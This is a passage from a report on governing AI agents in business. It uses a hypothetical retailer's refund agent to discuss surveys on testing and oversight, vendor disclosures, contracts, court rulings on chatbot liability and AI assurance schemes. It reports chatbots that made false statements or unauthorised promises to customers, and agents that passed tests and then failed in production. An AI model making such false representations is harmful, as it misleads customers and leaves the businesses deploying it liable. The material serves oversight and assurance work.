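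A retreat would make sense, though. In August, 61% of companies that test agents before release said that in the past year at least one agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Like the incident figures, this counts companies rather than agents, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the next agent is to fail. But enough companies have had such a failure to make managers cautious. In the July report, only 5% of companies fully trusted automated tests, and the most common complaint was that the tests matched real results poorly.

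### What builders say about their own agents

People who build agents give a different picture from managers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. It found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% of teams depend mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

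The paper's summary mentions 306 practitioners, but neither finding rests on 306 answers. Only 86 of the responses were about agents in production or in pilots with users, and the researchers based their main results on those. *Measuring Agents in Production*, in its later conference version, gives the survey's size as 86 deployed systems. Respondents could also skip any question, which shrinks the numbers further:

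| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in | 60 survey answers, so about 41 agents |
| 47% take fewer than five steps | The same 60, so about 28 agents |
| 74% of teams use human evaluation | 31 survey answers, so 23 teams |
| 70% use models as supplied, without further training | 14 of the 20 interviewed teams |
| 75% test without a fixed set of benchmark tasks | 15 of the 20 interviewed teams |

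If the 31 teams were a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be from about 57% to 86%. The word "mainly" is also doubtful, because teams could tick several methods. Evaluation by another model was ticked by 52%, and fixed rules by 42%. The answers show that most teams use people to check the work, but not that they rely on people more than on any other method.

A short run of steps is only a rough sign of caution, since the kettle refund takes only three steps and one of them moves money. The interviews are more informative because they cover what the agents are allowed to do. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, with freedom only within each stage. Another team's agent investigates faults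 in live systems but can only read from those systems and write a report for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automatic tests before anything went live.

This sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and events at the University of California, Berkeley, and teams with a badly run agent had little reason to accept an interview. Amazon, Google, IBM, Accenture and other companies with a stake in agents helped fund the research. Agents have also become more capable since 2025. According to Forrester, some now run for days or months, so the ten-step figure may already be out of date.

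More recent examples still show people making the final decision. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at the utility Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, while engineers review the results and decide. DBS now uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and its staff remain responsible for the analysis. Lorica warns that most such accounts come from vendors or the companies themselves.

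### Recklessness or caution

Companies may be rushing ahead. In the Economist Enterprise study, 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. In EY's September survey, 47% of decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). This figure is among the more believable ones because it is embarrassing to admit.

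The other reading is that companies are holding back in ways that questions about governance don't capture. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders in which only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes by themselves, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. This is close to what the six cyber security agencies advise. According to 24x7, 98% of cyber security respondents in a survey by Apono said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added reviews or narrowed their scope. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes a OneTrust survey in which 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. Apono sells access controls and OneTrust sells governance software, and both surveys count respondents who had only a single delayed project.

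So vendors can produce figures above 90% for either reading, and both readings may be true of the same company. A survey about company-wide governance won't show whether an agent has read-only access or is limited to a fixed list of tasks. A company whose one agent drafts internal reports may have no mature governance model for agents and not need one yet. Builders can't report on an agent that someone in another department connected to the customer database last week.

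The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed were cautious, but they put correctness ahead of security and mostly relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep the agent safe. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent with read-only access to such data may still leak it if it can also send messages.

The most likely explanation is that companies are fairly careful about how much they let their official agents do alone, but much less careful about access, records and the agents they don't know about. This accounts for why agents run for only a few steps at a time and why companies lack lists of their agents. It would also explain why managers who see a person approving each important action feel confident while their security colleagues don't. The evidence is uneven, since the evidence that companies are careful comes from builders who volunteered,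 while the evidence of carelessness comes largely from surveys that security companies paid for.

Companies can also be cautious about the wrong agents. Fierce Network quotes Shiva Varma of the research firm Gartner, who says companies either lock agents down or trust them fully. If they apply the same controls to every agent, simple ones get too many and autonomous ones too few. The retailer would make this mistake if it required the same approval for a tool that summarises complaints as for one that pays refunds.

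### Why the safeguards come late

Speed is the most obvious cause of the lag. In IBM's survey, 80% of technology chiefs said their mandate to transform the business came directly from the chief executive, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. Individual managers also have reason to move quickly. Each month that the retailer delays letting its agent pay small refunds costs it up to £16,000 in staff time. That cost appears in the budget, while the loss that better controls would prevent may never happen or may fall on another department.

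Slow approval makes this worse. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of managers wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective control, so about 79% of all managers wanted both. Among managers who did not ask for faster authorisation, only about 60% wanted better control. Pogorelec remarks that the people pushing to shorten the sign-off are the ones who don't trust it. These views are compatible, since the retailer's managers could reasonably call a review both too slow and too weak if it took three months and then missed the broad credential.

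Unclear ownership is a second cause. IBM (2026) says that two-thirds of technology chiefs are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% of managers said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Authority to stop a project is often weak too. Half of the companies in EY's March survey let their AI governance or ethics leaders halt an important project independently, while 42% required the board or chief executive to step in or approve.

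McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 for maturity, against 1.8 for those without one. Having an owner probably raises the score directly, because governance is one of the things it measures, and companies that take AI risk seriously are more likely both to name an owner and to score well. The gap therefore doesn't prove that naming an owner would raise a company's score by 0.8. Still, an agent without an owner has nobody to renew its tests or cancel its credentials, and naming one takes very little effort.

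Some companies also have agents that nobody approved. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 people in January 2026 and found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. The two figures are compatible, because a company that has found an unknown agent may be able to account for its activity.

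Precise estimates of unapproved use are doubtful. EY's March survey reports that 52% of AI projects within departments run without formal approval or oversight, but this figure is based on executives' beliefs about projects that nobody submitted to them. Evidence of the consequences is a little firmer. In the same survey, 45% of respondents reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees had used unauthorised AI tools, although those tools were not necessarily agents.

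Employees often know that they are breaking the rules. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne that they upload company information to their own AI app, that they understand the security implications, and that "blocking access doesn't work". A ban is unlikely to stop someone like this, but an approved tool that does the same job might, if the company can provide it before the employee finds an alternative.

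Approved projects can also turn into unknown agents. When a pilot ends and the team moves on, the agent's credentials may stay active. The EMA report found that many abandoned pilots had received credentials and access to live systems that nobody revoked. If the retailer drops its refund agent after the 5% trial and forgets the payment key, an attacker who finds the key could issue refunds, with nobody responsible for the agent or watching its alarms.

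## Working with vendors and consultants

An agent can also lose its owner when the consultancy that built it leaves at the end of the project. Few retailers employ anyone who has written an operating boundary or run a 5,400-case release test, so most would probably buy at least some of this work. They could buy a few weeks of advice or contract another firm to run the whole refund desk.

### What a company can buy and what it has to keep

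Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) describes how the largest accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) sell agents. The client gets agents that the firm has already built and tested, and the firm spreads the development cost over many clients. A consultancy that has set up refund agents for ten shops has probably already seen a payment tool that returns "pending", and would test for double refunds in the first week. It can also lend the retailer people it needs only for a short time, such as someone to write 300 hostile test requests.

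An integrator has no authority over its client's risks. It can recommend a daily cap of £20,000, but only the retailer can decide that losing £20,000 overnight is acceptable. The integrator also can't order better packaging for kettles, give refund reviewers a third minute for each check, or rule on whether a kettle that "makes a noise" is faulty. If nobody at the retailer makes these decisions, the integrator will have to guess, and may choose whatever lets the project finish on time.

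Consultants may also leave before the agent changes. Suppose they finish in March and the model developer retires the model in November. Its replacement needs the full release test. If only the consultancy has the test requests, correct answers and scripts, the retailer has to pay for them again or go without. The retailer should own them from the start, and one of its employees should run the whole test at least once before the consultants leave.

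Under a managed services contract, the firm stays and runs the work for several years, so it would still be there in November. PwC wants such contracts to bring in 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue, and KPMG is aiming for 15% to 20% of its US consulting fees. But the longer the firm runs the refund desk, the fewer people at the retailer can judge its work or take the work back. Laurie Hollingworth, who leads this business for EY in the Americas, says, "You become part of the fabric of their operation." That helps EY, but it could weaken the client's position when the contract comes up for renewal.

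### What vendors publish about their agents

A buyer can learn little from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, 13 of them on enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. It looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety.

| What the researchers found | Agents |
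|---|---|
| No documented guardrails | 9 of 30 |
| Options for setting up guardrails, but no documented sandboxing or containment | 7 of 13 enterprise agents |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| No information about testing by a third party | 23 of 30 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it runs by itself | 4 of 30 |

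A system card is a developer's report on a product's tests and risks. The four agents with their own cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) all come from companies that train their own models. Most other vendors build on those companies' models, and Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who rely on a card that covers only the model may get false assurance.

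Platforms for building agents leave much of the safety work to the customer. The customer typically fills in a template or draws a workflow, then chooses what starts the agent, which tools it has and which guardrails to switch on. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested the product by trying to break into it, but doesn't give the method or results. The platform chooses the model, so a customer can't insist on the one it tested.

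Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user". It is reasonable for a platform to leave some settings open, since it could not know that this retailer's limit should be £50. But an optional guardrail has no effect until someone at the customer learns that it exists, so a platform could give every payment tool a low default limit that applies until the customer deliberately raises it.

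The index has limits that make it unsuitable as a ranking. The researchers used public information and did no tests, so "none found" doesn't mean a guardrail is missing. Some vendors may show test results to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and many have probably changed since. It also leaves out specialised products, such as an agent sold only for handling refunds. Its blanks are most useful as questions to ask a vendor before buying.

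### What to obtain before signing

Cripps, a UK law firm, advises companies that buy an agent from a third party to test it thoroughly during procurement and to get contractual protections. The retailer could ask for the following:

| What to obtain | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Test results for the configured agent | Results with the retailer's own instructions, tools and limits, on past requests that the integrator hasn't seen |
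| Notice of model changes | 90 days' warning before a model version disappears, and notice before any change to filters or tool replies |
| Access to logs | Every tool call, result and permission check, in a form the retailer can search and keep after the contract ends |
| Incident reporting | A call within 24 hours if the vendor finds a fault that could affect the retailer, even if another customer suffered it first |
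| Rights to audit | An assessor of the retailer's choice may inspect settings, permissions and logs once a year and after a serious incident |
| A named owner for each control | The retailer's payments manager owns the cap, the vendor's security lead owns the input filter, and a named person answers the alarm at night |

The 90-day notice period is based on the retailer's timetable. Suppose the full release test takes two weeks, and fixing and retesting any problems takes another two. After that, the new version needs to run on 5% of small refunds for 30 days to handle 800 of them. The whole process takes 58 days if nothing goes wrong. With only 30 days' notice, the retailer would have to choose between using an untested model and having employees decide every refund.

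Naming owners prevents misunderstandings about words like "monitoring", which a vendor may use to mean only that it checks whether its servers are running. For 12 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reached its usage limit. Such a notice would not reveal that the agent had started paying £50 on every claim. If the contract has to name the person who checks the average refund, the retailer will find out before launch whether anyone has that job.

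The retailer won't get everything on the list. A large platform is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for a customer with 20,000 refund requests a month, though an integrator that needs the business may accept some of the duties. The retailer can do without advance notice of small changes, for example, because the nightly run of 200 fixed requests will often reveal them. But without the logs it can't find out why it paid a customer twice, so it should reject a vendor that won't provide them.

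The retailer could also hold back part of the integrator's fee, say £12,000 of £60,000, until the agent meets the minimum results the retailer set before testing. This gives the integrator a reason to fix faults, but also a reason to prefer easy tests, so the retailer should choose the test requests.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm built the agent. A business may also break the law if it doesn't check that its provider has prepared the agent properly. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

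One of the regulator's examples is a refund agent. The regulator wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly and check that its decisions reflect the nature of each request. A customer with a cracked kettle has different rights from one who changed their mind, so an agent that applies the same time limit to both could break the law thousands of times before anyone complains.

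The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

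The decision is well known but narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada tried to rely on contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might do better. It also depended on Moffatt having spent money because of the false answer. If the refund agent promises to pay for two kettles and the customer buys a replacement because of that promise, the customer has a similar claim. A customer who did not act on the promise would find this particular argument harder to make.

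German courts have since reached similar results. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in a case against Aesthetify, a beauty company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had built it using only accurate text from the company's website. Neither argument succeeded, partly because Aesthetify had been able to stop the false answers quickly once someone complained. The ruling was not final in June, and the court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

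Later that month, in LG München I (2026), a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Air Canada and Aesthetify had tried versions of the same defence and also lost.

A Chinese court took the opposite view of a different kind of company, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot gave a user asking about university admissions a wrong campus address and promised to pay ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, holding that the promise did not bind the provider and that a provider is liable only if it is at fault. The judgment is final.

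The idea of apparent authority helps reconcile the Air Canada and Hangzhou cases. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that a company can be bound by a representative whom it has led customers to trust. A retailer's refund agent carries the retailer's name and has the job of settling refunds, so customers have good reason to believe it. A general chatbot that invents a promise to pay has no such role. Courts are therefore likely to treat the retailer more like Air Canada than like the chatbot's provider in Hangzhou.

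These rulings all concern false statements. Courts have had fewer chances to decide who bears the loss when an agent takes a wrong action, although it would be odd if a company could escape responsibility for its agent's mistaken payment more easily than for its agent's false statement.

Whether the retailer can recover its loss from a supplier depends mainly on their contract. Suppose a platform costs £2,000 a month and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, or £24,000. This would cover one night's losses at the daily cap of £20,000. But if a fault in the platform exposed customers' addresses and cost £150,000 to put right, the retailer would have to pay the remaining £126,000 itself.

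The customer may also use an agent. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned its customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### New EU rules that leave out lost money

The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product. ActuIA explains that a company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand, and must compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. An integrator that puts its name on an agent could therefore be liable even if another company trained the model, and it can't use a contract clause to avoid paying the victim.

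The rules cover injury, psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A customer who never receives a £32 refund can't claim under them, and neither can a retailer that pays it twice. But suppose a customer tells the agent that a kettle is sparking, the agent replies that it is safe to use, and the customer is burned. The customer might claim against the makers of both the agent and the kettle, though courts haven't yet decided whether bad advice from an agent counts as a defect.

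Member states have to bring the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that three of the 27 states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. A company that sells across the EU may face different rules in different countries for some time. The retailer in this example sells only in the UK, so the directive doesn't cover its agent.

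The rules also make records more valuable. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They will also be able to presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A seller that can't get logs from its supplier may struggle to rebut that presumption. Reed Smith advises companies to specify in their contracts who supplies safety updates, who shares information and who compensates whom.

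National law, including contract law and rules on fault, still governs financial losses, and the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves it in place. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed some of the remaining gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the case for trying again. Lawmakers were divided over this in late October, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the contract is still the retailer's main protection.

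### Firms that measure the gap, build agents and check them

Some of the firms that tell companies their safeguards are inadequate also sell services to address the problem. EY and Deloitte have both published surveys on these inadequate safeguards (three are EY's), and both run business functions for clients with the help of agents and are developing AI assurance services. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, reports that PwC is also developing such services.

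A firm that sells governance has little reason to ask survey questions that would show a company needs less of it, though this doesn't make the surveys false. The conflict of interest is greater when a firm assesses an agent that its own colleagues built. If it charges £40,000 for the assessment and £500,000 a year to run the refund desk on a five-year contract, an unfavourable conclusion could put at risk more than 60 times the assessment fee. Bloomberg Government reports that managed services contracts often bundle advice, tax and assurance, and that firms use them to find other services to sell. Even an honest assessor who shares the builders' training and methods may also share their blind spots.

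Lawmakers dealt with a similar problem in financial auditing. In the US, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed company from designing or implementing that company's financial information systems. EU law has a similar ban for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Building a refund agent that writes to the company's accounts might fall under these bans, but building an agent that only sorts complaints probably wouldn't. The international ethics code for accountants also covers other assurance work. It bars a firm from taking over management's responsibility for whatever the firm assesses, and requires the firm to address the risk of reviewing its own work.

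So an accountancy firm that set the refund agent's limits for the retailer shouldn't sign an independent conclusion about them. But these rules apply to auditors and accountants, so a software vendor can call its own check "assurance" without following them. According to Scottish Financial News, UK government research found that AI developers provide much of the country's AI assurance.

The firms answer this concern publicly by pointing largely to their reputation as financial auditors, which they hope to carry over to AI. They also have a financial reason to be careful, since they could face large claims if a product they approved failed. Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, cites this risk and says the firm is "still quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance about an AI model. This candour is reassuring, because a firm interested only in fees would have little reason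 to offer it. But a firm that also built the agent still has a conflict of interest, despite its reputation and the risk of claims.

The simplest protection is to have one firm build the agent and another assess it. Someone who doesn't run the project should choose the second firm, and that firm's fee shouldn't depend on the result. This costs more, because the second firm has to learn how the agent works. The retailer could reasonably test the refund agent on small refunds itself and pay for an outside assessment only before it raises the £50 limit.

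### Deloitte's refund in Australia

A separate firm can still do poor work. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the price, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives.

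The department called the work, which assessed whether a system worked properly, an "independent assurance review" and said its substance still stood after Deloitte corrected the references. That may be true, but a reader who finds an invented court quotation has good reason to doubt the passages they can't check. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had such processes, but its staff didn't use them on this report.

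This one report doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it gives clients a reason to check a sample of any consultant's work. If an integrator reports that the refund agent decided 98% of 3,000 past requests correctly, the retailer can pick 100 of them at random and have an employee check the agent's decisions. If the figure is right, the employee should find about two mistakes. Ten would almost certainly mean the agent is less accurate than the integrator reported.

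## What an independent assessor can establish

Rechecking 100 decisions may satisfy the retailer, but its insurer can't see the refund records and has little reason to trust the retailer's account of them. If the insurer requires independent confirmation that the payment limits work before it will cover losses from the agent, the retailer has to hire an assessor that neither built the agent nor profits from approving it.

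### From a claim to a signed report

The assessor and the retailer first agree on a claim specific enough to test, such as "Throughout November, the agent could not pay more than £50 for any item." A single payment of £51 would disprove that claim, whereas "Our refund agent is safe" is too vague.

Next they choose criteria, the rules for judging whether the claim is true. For example, they need to decide whether the agent has broken the £50 limit if it pays £30 twice for the same toaster. They should set the criteria before anyone looks at the data and let the insurer read them, because almost any agent can pass if the criteria are easy enough.

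The assessor then gathers evidence, such as the payment company's ledger, the software's settings and the history of who changed them. The ledger is better evidence than a spreadsheet from the refund team, who could have edited it. *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, published by Mondaq, lists the usual ways of testing controls, which are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records and repeating a procedure independently. Asking is the weakest of these, since the payments manager may believe a cap is still in place when someone switched it off in October.

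Sure separates evidence that something happened from proof that a control held, and records may provide only the first. If the November ledger contains no payment above £50, the £50 cap may work, or the agent may never have tried to spend more. The assessor can test the cap by attempting a £51 payment.

Finally, the assessor reaches a conclusion and reports it. If the ledger includes one payment of £55 that went through while an engineer had the cap switched off for ten minutes, the assessor has to report it. The sum is trivial, but the claim was that this could not happen. The report should also describe the claim, the criteria and the work done, and identify who may rely on the conclusion.

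How much work the assessor does depends on the level of assurance. Professional standards for accountants, including the international standard ISAE 3000, define two levels. Reasonable assurance is the higher level. The assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, for example, "In our opinion, the limit operated throughout November." For limited assurance, the assessor does less, often relying mainly on questions and a search for unusual figures, and concludes only that nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest that the limit had failed.

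In the retailer's case, an assessor giving limited assurance might interview the payments manager, read the current settings and look at the monthly totals. None of that would reveal the ten-minute gap. For reasonable assurance, the assessor would probably compare the history of settings with individual payments and find the gap. Even reasonable assurance is no guarantee, and ISAE 3000 doesn't attach a percentage to either level.

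### What each scheme examines

Companies can already obtain several kinds of certificate or report about AI. They cover different things, from a whole organisation down to one installed agent:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a good result doesn't show about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether this agent pays the right refunds |
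| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls, for example over security | Whether the agent decides correctly, or the retailer chose safe settings |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the applicant selects | How it behaves with tools, data or limits outside the selected scope |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | The provider's controls and the selected agent | Whether the retailer's own caps and permissions work |
| IDW PS 861 | An AI system | How the system behaves in another company's configuration |
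| Assurance on one deployment | The agent as installed, for a stated use | How it behaves after a change, or in any other use |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the roles, policies and processes an organisation uses to control its AI. Hsu and colleagues call it the existing regime closest to certifiability, but they note that it does not cover how any particular agent behaves. In principle, the retailer could hold the certificate even if its agent paid twice for every kettle, provided it had a sound process for finding and correcting such faults.

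The standard does have an unusually strong system for checking the firms that issue its certificates. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes a companion standard on these firms' competence and impartiality. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, watches firms carry out assessments before it accredits them. The first seven were nearing accreditation around September 2025.

SOC 2 is a type of report from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on the controls of companies that provide services to others. The provider makes a statement about its own controls, and an accountant then examines it. This is an examination in the US sense, which gives reasonable assurance. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. For the retailer, a Type 2 report on its platform vendor might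 show that no engineer could change the harness without approval between January and June. That would be useful, but the agent could still have misread "pending" as a failed payment throughout that period.

The AICPA is revising the criteria behind SOC 2. Its draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Until the new criteria are in place, a buyer should check whether a vendor's SOC 2 report covers its agents at all.

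AIUC-1 is designed specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, explains that AIUC tests the agent technically while a separate auditor reviews the evidence and writes the report. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Schellman, the first firm to become an auditor under the scheme, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks.

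The applicant decides which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers, and that choice matters more than the name of the scheme. Zeltser treats AIUC-1 mainly as a certificate for vendors, while Schellman describes it as an assessment of specific deployments. Both can be right. A retailer learns little about its own £50 cap from a vendor's certificate for a standard refund agent, but a certificate for the retailer's own installation could cover the cap too.

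AIUC also has several roles that an independent assessor would normally keep apart. It wrote the framework and accredits the auditors. Schellman says AIUC's staff help applicants fix gaps before testing whether the fixes work. AIUC then issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but a weaker one for agents it doesn't insure and for harm its policies don't cover. Schellman says it never acts as a consultant. That protects the independence of the audit, but not of the technical tests, which AIUC runs.

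In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The joint offering should save buyers from matching up two separate documents. But however comprehensive it is, a review of a vendor can't cover the credentials and caps that each customer sets up afterwards.

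Germany's audit standard-setter, the IDW, has issued PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems, the business journalist Christopher Alkan reports. Such an audit is closer to what the retailer needs than an audit of a management system. But an auditor could reach a favourable conclusion about an AI system that never moves money, so the retailer would need to check which system the auditor examined, against which criteria, and whether the audit covered the payment tool.

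A company can also commission assurance on its own deployment. PwC UK (2025) offers formal independent assurance over AI controls, which it keeps distinct from its advisory work. This assurance best fits the insurer's question, but the retailer and the assessor have to write the claim themselves, and another company's report may use different terms. A shared format would make such reports easier to compare.

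### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose one in their Agent Reliability Profile, a short signed document about a single deployment. They write it as

P = {S, E, F, V, I}

where S is the operating boundary, E the evidence, F the floors, or minimum test results, V the period and conditions in which the claim is valid, and I the identity of the issuer and the deployment, with signatures. If the agent misses a safety floor, the company can't issue the Profile.

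The document has the same structure at each of three levels of assurance. The levels differ in who tests the agent, if anyone does:

| Level | What happens | What the company may claim | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | The company compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | This is what it believes it has deployed | The payments manager signs a page that lists the caps |
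| 2. Validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions | The retailer's team runs the release tests |
| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report | The same, with someone else doing the testing | An outside firm runs them |

Level 1 is cheap enough for a company to cover every agent it has, and it can still reveal problems. Each entry is labelled with its source (a measurement, a setting, a document or someone's statement) or marked as missing. If the policy allows the agent only to read customer records but its credential also lets it edit them, the Profile has to show the conflict. At Level 2, the company tests what the credential actually allows.

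The autonomy tier, the operating domain, the actions and the controls can each have a different level. The overall level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L<sub>T</sub>, L<sub>O</sub>, L<sub>A</sub>, L<sub>C</sub>)

Suppose an outside firm has verified the refund agent's actions and controls, the retailer itself has tested the domain, and nobody has tested how the agent hands cases to staff. The whole Profile is then at Level 1. This stops the retailer from advertising the agent as "verified" based on its payment cap alone.

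In both of the paper's worked examples, the claim lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that normally void a Profile include a new use, a more consequential type of action, wider access, the removal of a critical control, and a new model or harness that could alter the behaviour the company tested. If many agents run on a shared platform with its own Profile, a breach of the platform's limits voids all the agents' Profiles.

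A separate label covers comparison between companies. To earn it, an agent must be tested in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. This makes scores comparable but doesn't necessarily reveal more about how the agent behaves in its own workplace, so the label doesn't raise the level.

The proposal is a working draft from September 2026. Hsu and colleagues report no trials. They set out a five-phase plan, which starts by checking whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. The plan allows for stopping if the documents prove expensive to produce or don't help anyone make decisions. It doesn't settle who qualifies as an independent assessor until the fourth phase, so Level 3 is still mostly an idea. The draft covers only financial services, though its structure could work elsewhere.

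A Profile also does not cover fairness, compliance with consumer law or the adequacy of cyber security. An agent with a verified Profile could still apply the wrong time limit to customers with faulty kettles, because that limit is in the retailer's policy.

### A one-page claim for small refunds

The retailer doesn't have to wait for the final version to borrow the structure. A claim for refunds on items priced at £50 or less might look like this:

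| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The model version, harness, tools and credentials in use on 1 January 2027. Owner: the payments manager |
| Claim | The agent decides at least 97.5% of requests correctly and can't pay outside the limits below |
| Autonomy | Works alone and passes doubtful cases to staff (T3) |
| Domain | Household goods priced at £50 or less that UK customers bought on the retailer's own website |
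| Permitted actions | Open the order in question, reply to that customer, pay one refund per item to the original card |
| Prohibited actions | Open other customers' orders, pay another card, change its own limits, create other agents |
| Controls | The payment software enforces £50 per item and £20,000 a day, and pauses payments when the hourly average reaches £40 |
| Minimum results | At most 60 wrong decisions in 3,000 past requests, no double payments in 300 tests with faulty tools, every reported injury passed to staff |
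| Evidence | The retailer ran all the tests, and an outside assessor repeated those on the payment software. Overall level: 2 |
| Not covered | Dearer items, orders through other websites, whether customers tell the truth, whether the refund policy is lawful |
| Valid until | 31 January 2027, or any change to the model, instructions, tools, access or limits |

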